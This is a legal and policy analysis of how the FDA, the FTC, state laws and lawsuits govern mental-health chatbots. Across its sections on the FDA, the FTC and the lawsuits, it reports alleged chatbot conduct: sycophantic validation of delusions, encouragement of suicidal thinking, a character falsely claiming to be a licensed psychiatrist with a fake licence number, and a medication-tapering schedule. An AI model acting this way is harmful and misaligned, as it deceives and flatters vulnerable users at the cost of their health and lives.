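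When software may legally be a device but poses little risk, the FDA often uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce some or all of its requirements. It can reverse that choice without a new law, but outsiders can rarely force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce.

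FDA regulations let the agency infer a company's intent from a product's advertising, design and circumstances of sale, so a disclaimer does not settle the question. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) makes this point about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI markets as something other than a diagnostic tool even though it draws on medical records that users upload.

Agencies face a harder question when users supply the medical purpose themselves. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. This is good evidence of a gap in oversight but weaker evidence that developers intend a medical use. A company that trains its model on therapy sessions and adds a depression questionnaire would have trouble denying a medical purpose. OpenAI could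 more plausibly deny one for ordinary ChatGPT, which people also use for essays and recipes.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The discussion therefore largely excluded the chatbots most people use.

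The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Members thought it could bring treatment to people sooner, particularly in rural areas. They wanted trials to compare the chatbot with a stronger control than a waiting list and to count how often it missed signs of danger. They also wanted to know whether patients coped better in daily life, which a symptom questionnaire can miss.

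Committee members were much warier of a version sold without a prescription. If the chatbot also diagnosed depression by itself, it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which the committee thought current systems could not do reliably. For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted large pediatric trials and continuous oversight by a clinician.

Two speakers raised sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell patients what they want to hear. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, called it a major vulnerability of language models, and Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said it could create risks in consumer products. But the committee's recorded advice, which covers bias, false information, missed danger signs and overuse, does not mention sycophancy. A company could follow that advice without ever testing its chatbot for the problem.

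Some comments at the meeting also supported criticism of the timed reminders that states require. One speaker said people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems do.

### The 2026 discussion paper and pilot

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all types of medical devices. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to rate risk by what the software does and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Software that tells a person what to do would be rated riskier than software that only informs, and adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower the rating. The FDA also asks how to treat conversations that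 start with information and move toward instructions.

Under the approach the paper explores, a company would test the finished product on a fixed set of skills and then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical use. After an update, it could repeat the tests and compare the scores. This is a sensible design for chatbots because it tests the whole product's behavior and accounts for changes in that behavior.

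For now, the FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, only raises questions. On its page for the paper, the agency says it is not changing policy or addressing whether it would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments on the new paper.

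The FDA has not authorized a generative AI chatbot for any mental health condition. According to Moen's tracker, the agency's list of AI devices held 1,614 authorizations as of September 29, 2026, and none was for such a chatbot. (Moen's tracker also lists no public FDA action after the November meeting, but this overlooks the August paper.) The agency has cleared psychiatric software that is not conversational AI. In July 2026, for example, it cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

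An AI therapy service can nonetheless reach patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician, to provide cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety or depression by phone. The calls last 20 minutes and are for people on Medicare, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says the agency may waive enforcement of its premarket requirements while a company collects data, and expects the company to seek authorization later.

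The pilot could conflict with the Illinois therapy act, which bars licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A therapist who oversaw Limbic's calls in Illinois could not easily argue that federal law preempted the state ban, because the FDA would only have agreed not to enforce some of its own rules.

### Whether the FDA is neglecting its job

Christopher Robertson, a professor of law and public health at Boston University, thinks the FDA is letting chatbot companies evade the law. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), he said the agency was "giving companies carte blanche like the Wild Wild West" although Congress had clearly given it authority. In his view, software that tries to practice medicine can still be a device, so both the FDA and a state could have a claim to regulate it.

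Robertson's argument is strong for chatbots that offer to diagnose or treat people. A Character.AI chatbot called "Emilie" told a Pennsylvania investigator that he might be depressed and that it was a licensed psychiatrist. The company says that its characters, which users create, are fictional and carry disclaimers. The FDA declined to tell Payne whether AI doctor chatbots fall under its rules, which is hard to defend. Robertson's argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot whose maker promises no medical benefit.

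The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) defends restraint, arguing that mental health chatbots offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises without claiming to treat any specific condition, and so don't justify the expense of FDA review. That description fits some wellness apps but not the whole market, since Limbic's service is for people with anxiety or depression.

Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the app Ash, told the committee that a well-designed wellness chatbot can help people at low risk under existing rules. Slingshot would benefit from that conclusion, and it had earlier marketed Ash as AI designed for therapy. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research gave the best reply, saying that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so a wellness tool may become something much more serious within days with no change in its label.

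A better argument for restraint is that strict review of purpose-built therapy chatbots could push people toward general-purpose ones that nobody reviews. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab built Therabot, urged the FDA to consider the widespread use of general-purpose chatbots and warned against rigid rules tied to single diagnoses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment. These are good reasons to make review quick and proportionate, but they do not explain why the FDA should leave companies unsure which products need it.

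### One chatbot, four routes to market

Suppose a company uses another company's language model to build a chatbot that helps adults with depression. Six months after launch, an update to that model makes the chatbot more agreeable. A user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful. The chatbot congratulates him, and he ends up in the hospital. What the FDA would have known and whether he could sue depend on how the company brought the product to market.

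| Route | Evidence the FDA would see | Test for sycophancy over long conversations? | Model updates | State injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness app | None | No | The company decides | Nearly all survive |
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an existing device, software tests and probably a trial | Only if the FDA asks | New clearance for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them | Most survive |
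| De Novo | Risk analysis and probably a trial for a new type of device | Only if the FDA requires it | As for 510(k) | Most survive |
| Premarket approval | Full review of safety and effectiveness, normally with trials | Only if the FDA asks | FDA permission for changes affecting safety or effectiveness, unless an agreed plan covers them | Design and warning claims barred; parallel claims survive |

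If the company sold the chatbot as a wellness app, it would advertise help with stress and low mood and avoid the word "depression." It could accept the model update overnight. The user could bring an ordinary tort claim, since the FDA would have imposed no requirement that displaced state law. But he would have no federal file on the company's testing to help him prove that the design was defective.

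To get 510(k) clearance, the company would have to find a similar device already on the market. Existing digital therapies are subject to "special controls," which are binding rules for one type of device. FDA officials told the committee that these include software validation, hazard analysis, labeling and well-controlled clinical trials, so the evidence could be much better than it was for the pacemaker lead in *Lohr*. But a generative chatbot, unlike a scripted program, can improvise replies, such as praise for stopping medication. The FDA might decide that it raises different safety questions and refuse the comparison. Zuckerman thinks this route is inappropriate for generative chatbots.

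The **De Novo** route is for a new type of device that has low to moderate risk and no suitable existing device to compare it with. The FDA would write special controls for the type, and later chatbots could then seek 510(k) clearance by comparison with the first. This route is the best opportunity to require a sycophancy test, because the requirement would also apply to those later chatbots. The agency could adapt the paired test that Stanford Law School discusses, using simulated patients who differ only in whether they hope to stop their medication.

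Special controls can block some lawsuits. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a tampon box needed a stronger warning about toxic shock syndrome, because the FDA had specified what tampon warnings must say. If the FDA specified a chatbot's warning about medication, a claim that the warning should have gone further might fail for the same reason. If the controls did not address sycophancy, a claim about it would probably survive.

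Under premarket approval, the FDA would study the whole product, and under *Riegel* its approval would bar most claims over the design and warnings. Approval could bar the user's claim even if nobody had tested for sycophancy, although he could argue that the agency had never considered the danger. State statutes would also be vulnerable to preemption. California might be unable to enforce its suicide protocol against this chatbot if the protocol differed from the one the FDA had approved.

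The update might let his lawsuit proceed, because if the company needed permission for the change and did not get it, he could bring a parallel claim based on that violation. The company might answer that the update fell within a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make changes that the FDA has agreed to in advance. Such plans suit predictable changes, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify ahead of time. Here the company might not even control them. The August paper suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments on updates, but the company selling the chatbot would remain responsible for it.

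A clinical trial might not reveal the problem under any of these routes. Average depression scores could improve while the chatbot encouraged a few patients to make bad decisions, and a trial of the original version would provide little evidence about the updated one. The committee's request for evidence on daily functioning would help somewhat.

FDA review can therefore leave a user worse off in court without making the chatbot less sycophantic. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the committee that companies may "shield themselves" behind FDA authorization of an autonomous device. That danger is greatest with premarket approval. Giving companies legal protection in exchange for review would be fair only if the agency had examined the behavior that later caused the harm.

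### What the FTC can do

The FTC can act against a chatbot company without showing that its product is medical, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices across most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

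The FTC's power to police deceptive practices works well against false credentials and untested claims. The agency alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer," had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in 2025. The FTC could make a similar case against a company that advertised an "AI therapist" without evidence to support the claim. The agency also accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing users' health data with advertisers despite promising to keep it private, and BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million.

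Neither case was about how a chatbot treated people in conversation. The FTC came closer in January 2025, when it announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department alleging that Snap's My AI chatbot posed risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, objected that the complaint misapplied the statute and conflicted with the First Amendment.

Ferguson's FTC nonetheless opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement, design characters and enforce age limits. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not accuse them of breaking the law or require them to change anything. Such inquiries can lead to a report or enforcement cases, but they can take years.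 The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

Sycophancy would be difficult for the FTC to police. A company that never promised candor has not obviously deceived anyone when its chatbot flatters a user. The FTC could argue that the practice is unfair because users cannot avoid a bias they do not notice. But under the agency's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, while unwarranted risks to health and safety can. The FTC would therefore have a much stronger case against a chatbot that praises people for stopping their medication than against one that slowly turns a user against a family member.

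The FTC's power to collect money is also limited. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks an existing order or certain rules, such as those on children's online privacy. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ended the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. The FTC can still seek refunds through slower procedures, and companies can agree to pay in a settlement. Injured users cannot sue under Section 5 themselves.

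In mid-2025 the FTC also had only about 1,200 employees, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, planned to cut that number to around 1,100. They handle mergers, fraud and privacy for the whole country. President Trump's December order asked the agency for a policy statement on the preemption of state laws, which would not give it more staff or new powers over chatbots.

### Harms that no federal agency reviews

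Neither agency checks an ordinary companion or general-purpose chatbot before release for any of these behaviors:

- agreeing with users against their interests
- reinforcing delusions
- making users dependent on it
- encouraging self-harm or mishandling a suicidal conversation

The FDA could review all four in a chatbot sold as a treatment, but it has not yet authorized one. The FTC can investigate some of them afterward, and its 2025 inquiry focused on children and teenagers. Adults who confide in chatbots marketed without medical claims have the least federal protection.

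The August discussion paper applies only to medical devices, so adopting all of it would not close this gap. The FDA could narrow the gap by stating that certain features, such as screening users for depression, make a chatbot a device regardless of how it is labeled. The FTC could help by treating a company's failure to test for known dangers as an unfair practice. Neither step would replace the crisis protocols in the state companion laws. If Congress preempted those laws, the FTC could still act against a company that falsely advertised such a protocol, but a company that made no promises would have no specific federal duty to refer a suicidal user to help.

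## What lawsuits could still do

If Congress removed the state chatbot statutes but left general state law alone, as most of the proposals would, injured users could still sue for compensation, and attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection and licensing laws. Both are already doing so. Judges have let several cases continue, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reported in August that suits over health-related AI had not yet produced decisions on whether a company was liable.

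### What a judge decided about Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after confiding for months in a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to court documents described in ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*, he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and it encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google, where the technology began.

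In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and let most of the case go forward. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so she did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. The table relies mainly on *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that is highly critical of the ruling.

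| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The app's design was defective | Allowed | It allegedly lacked safeguards such as age checks |
| The chatbot's words made it a defective product | Dismissed | Product liability does not cover ideas or expression |
| The company failed to warn of the danger | Allowed | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known |
| The company was negligent | Allowed | It released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control |
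| The company deceived consumers | Allowed | Some characters insisted they were real people or had labels such as "Therapist" |
| Google supplied a defective part | Allowed | Google's model allegedly underlay the chatbot |
| Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product | Allowed | Google employees had allegedly raised concerns before the technology left the company |
| The company intentionally caused emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough |

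The line between an app's design and its words matters because of strict liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect even if they were careful. Courts have traditionally applied that rule to physical things and treated software as a service or a collection of ideas. The Congressional Research Service finds that some courts now extend the rule to mass-marketed software when the alleged harm comes from features the developer controls.

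The claim against Google could matter for other companion apps, since small firms often build them on a larger company's model. Eric Goldman's blog warns that model makers might stop letting outside developers use their models. That is possible, but Garcia alleged more than ordinary licensing, claiming that Google had helped integrate its model into the app and knew of the danger.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges do not have to follow. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that families had filed similar suits against the two companies in New York, Texas and Colorado.

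### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denied causing Adam's death in its written answer, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. Neither account has been tested at trial.

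In February 2026 a California court coordinated *Raine* and 11 other suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and giving people information about how to harm themselves. Five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion were over deaths, and three of the dead were adults, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

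The group had grown to 33 suits by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April, filed one of the newest. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. By his count, reported in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will probably lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

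Two further suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users, and that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the state case was no reason to pause or dismiss the federal one. Courthouse News quotes him doubting that the state case would resolve the federal one. The ruling concerned where the parties could litigate and did not endorse the estate's account of what ChatGPT did.

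### Sycophancy as a design defect

Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect in either of two ways. The first is the customer expectations test, which the Raines rely on. An ordinary customer might expect a chatbot to be polite, but not to agree that his mother is spying on him. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

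In a sycophancy case, much of the evidence would be about the model's training. The plaintiff would try to show that the developer rewarded the model for pleasing users, should have foreseen the result, and could have released a less flattering version. OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o update would help support all three claims. The developer could reply that a less agreeable model would have been worse at something else, such as comforting people.

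*Garcia* is a problem for this theory because Conway dismissed the part of the product claim that rested on the chatbot's expression. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design, but flattery consists of words. Goldman's blog calls the distinction between design and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That criticism is strongest in cases like sycophancy.

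A plaintiff could reduce the problem by focusing on how the model reaches its answers. An expert could run the paired test that Stanford Law School discusses, which varies only the user's hopes. If the chatbot's conclusions followed those hopes, the defect would be that its judgment depends on the user's wishes, whatever opinion it expresses. Courts have not yet ruled on that argument, and some judges would probably still see it as a complaint about speech.

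### Proving that a chatbot caused a death or delusion

The plaintiff must also show that the defect probably contributed to the injury. In California a defect can be one substantial cause among several, so a history of mental illness does not automatically defeat a claim, but it does give the company another explanation for the injury. The Soelberg estate's own complaint describes his divorce and alcohol abuse, and alleges that ChatGPT created a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe."

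Suicide is another obstacle because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to someone else's negligence. They make exceptions, such as when a defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. Harm to other people is even harder to link to a chatbot. Seeborg noted that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death may be a separate question from whether it caused her son's suicide. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

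Chat logs give these families better evidence than most people have after a suicide. A log might show that a user rejected an idea in March, that the chatbot kept returning to it, and that he had adopted it by April. It could also show the chatbot repeatedly urging him to get help, as OpenAI says happened with Adam Raine. But a log leaves out the user's sleep, medication, friendships and arguments at home. It also cannot show what he would have done if the chatbot had disagreed with him.

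The experiments on sycophancy help only a little, because they did not measure psychosis or suicide. A plaintiff could ask the company to run the user's messages through an older or later version of the model. If that version challenged the delusion, a safer design was probably feasible. A jury would still have to rely on psychiatrists to judge whether the user would have listened to it.

Causation may be easier to prove when a chatbot gives one piece of dangerous advice than when it agrees with a user for months. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the records show that she followed the schedule, doctors can testify about its physical effects, but they could say much less about how a chatbot's repeated agreement affected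 someone's beliefs.

### State suits under older laws

Attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty because consumer protection and licensing laws often do not require proof that the company injured a particular person. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI on May 5, 2026. The state says that "Emilie," the chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave its investigator a fake license number, and that this violated a law against practicing medicine without a license. The state's medical board wants an order to stop the practice.

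The company's best defense may be that a user created Emilie. Randi Seigel, a lawyer quoted by Payne, thinks the case raises the question of how closely a developer must police what its users build. Even if Pennsylvania wins, the effect could be narrow. Character.AI could stop its chatbots from claiming licenses without changing anything else about how they treat a depressed user. (The epilepsy suit tries a broader version of the theory, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine when it designed the schedule.)

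Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) argues that the complaint gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators which problems they might address. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, these states mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The claims the states consider misleading include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app.

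The eight states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. This use of deception law is clever because telling parents that a product is safe while training it to flatter their children might be deceptive even if the flattery alone is not. OpenAI could answer that general statements about safety are too vague to be false, or that it disclosed the problem itself in 2025. As of mid-October, no court had ruled on these new complaints.

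A broad enough federal preemption clause can also override general consumer protection acts. The Congressional Research Service describes suits by patients who say health insurers used AI to deny their claims. Two courts held that the Medicare statute preempted state consumer protection claims against private Medicare plans, although a breach of contract claim survived. Another court let similar claims proceed under the federal law on employee benefits, which has a savings clause. An AI statute that preserved "generally applicable" law in vague terms could divide courts in the same way.

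### Section 230

Section 230, the liability shield for websites, covers only information "provided by another information content provider." A chatbot's reply does not fit this description well, because the company's own model generates it. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling.

OpenAI nonetheless raised Section 230 as a defense in its answer to the Raines' complaint. A company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing, or responds to what the user typed. That argument seems weak because the statute also treats anyone who helps develop content as a provider of it. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument about characters that users design, but the model still writes the conversation from the user's description.

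In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict that it and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI could hardly make that argument about ChatGPT, because its users mostly read what ChatGPT writes.

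Even a company with a plausible Section 230 defense may now have to wait longer to use it. In August, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's attempts to appeal before trial in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen. Masnick and Beadon object in *Section 230 stories* that the ruling undermines the law's main benefit, which was to end bad cases as early as possible. Losing that benefit is a serious problem for a small website. For injured chatbot users, the ruling reduces the risk that an early appeal will delay their case for a year or more before they see any evidence.

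### The First Amendment

Free speech is probably the more serious barrier. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot said. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* says a "mountain" of precedent supports the first argument. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a recent example discussed on Goldman's blog, a court in Illinois relied partly on the First Amendment in rejecting claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive.

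Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage." MTSU's First Amendment site reports that she did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. A post on Goldman's blog describes her position as baffling because stringing words together is speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also describes the ruling as mistaken. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory." FIRE had urged an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), saying the issue had "profound implications for free speech," but the parties settled first.

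The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech of some kind. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) agrees that it is speech under current doctrine, but deplores where that doctrine has led. An injured user may still be able to sue, however, because the law already allows some suits over words, such as those for fraud, malpractice and defamation. In July 2026, for example, a court ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements its AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

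Many of the older cases involved songs, films or games sold to the public. A chatbot replies to one person, who may have just said that he wants to die. That looks more like a conversation with a counselor than a record album, and a judge could reasonably treat it differently. A chatbot's flattery in an ordinary conversation is harder to separate from protected opinion.

State chatbot statutes face the same barrier, whether or not Congress preempts them. The closest rulings so far concern social media:

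- In November 2025 a court blocked a Colorado law that would have made platforms display state-approved warnings. NetChoice (2025), the trade group that sued, called them a way to promote the government's controversial views.
- In December a court blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can be harmful, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).
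- In August 2026 California won a round. TikTok, Meta and YouTube had asked a court to block the state's limits on personalized feeds for minors, and Judge Edward Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) refused.

A required notice that a chatbot is AI should be safer from free speech challenges than Colorado's warnings, because the Supreme Court gives states more room to require plain factual disclosures from businesses. A required notice that chatbots cause dependence would be easier to challenge, since the evidence is disputed. Washington's ban on manipulating minors partly resembles the Arkansas law, though it names particular tactics and protects only children. If a court struck it down on free speech grounds, a federal law with the same ban would probably fail too. Some of the state rules that preemption might block may therefore be unenforceable anyway.

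### Lawsuits compared with statutes

Lawsuits are slow. A year after the Raines sued, the San Francisco judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By contrast, California signed its companion chatbot law two months after they sued, and the law took effect less than three months later. Emergencies can be an exception. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her lawyer said a judge acted in less than one business day, and OpenAI's block on the account stayed in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But someone slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot cannot point to a specific danger from another person, as she could.

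People do sue over nonfatal harm, as in three of the eight suits in the San Francisco motion. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a man's allegation that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, also announced suits in October over mental health harms. These are still severe injuries. Few lawyers would take the case of a man who stopped speaking to his sister because a chatbot agreed with him, since he would have trouble proving causation or damages. Current statutes do little for him, but a legislature could write one that helps, without waiting for anyone to show an injury.

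Lawsuits are better than statutes at uncovering what a company knew. In the stalking case, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs within days. Statutes produce information more regularly, but usually less of it. California's annual count of crisis referrals, for example, would never reveal an internal warning about flattery. But the public may not see what a lawsuit uncovers. *Garcia* ended before a trial could make Character.AI's and Google's internal records public.

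Supporters of a national rule have the better argument on consistency. Nine states are pursuing similar claims against OpenAI in separate state courts, which could reach nine different answers. Coordinating the private suits in San Francisco reduces that problem within California, but juries there could still disagree. Verdicts also give companies less guidance than a statute such as Washington's, which lists some of the tactics it prohibits. Companies trying to behave well and their users would both prefer to have that list in advance.

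### A federal right to sue

The AI LEAD Act would make some of these answers uniform without taking away the right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm from unsafe designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what a system does. Injured people, the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could all sue. The bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could still adopt stronger protections.

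This would resolve the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, at least for the federal claim. It would also give injured users some protection against preemption. A clause that displaced state "requirements" could end a family's state tort claim, as *Riegel* did for patients, but it would leave a separate federal claim in place.

The bill would not make causation easier to prove in a case like Soelberg's. The First Amendment limits federal liability as much as state liability, and companies could still raise Section 230 as a defense unless Congress ruled that out. Congress should also address Public Knowledge's concern about small open-source developers. It could partly do so by placing the main duties on whoever runs the chatbot, because that company sees the conversations and can change how the system responds.

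According to the Congressional Research Service, two other Senate bills, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026, would regulate general-purpose chatbots while mostly preserving stronger state protections. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act is unusual among federal chatbot proposals because it is meant for older adults, whom an exception limited to child safety would not cover.
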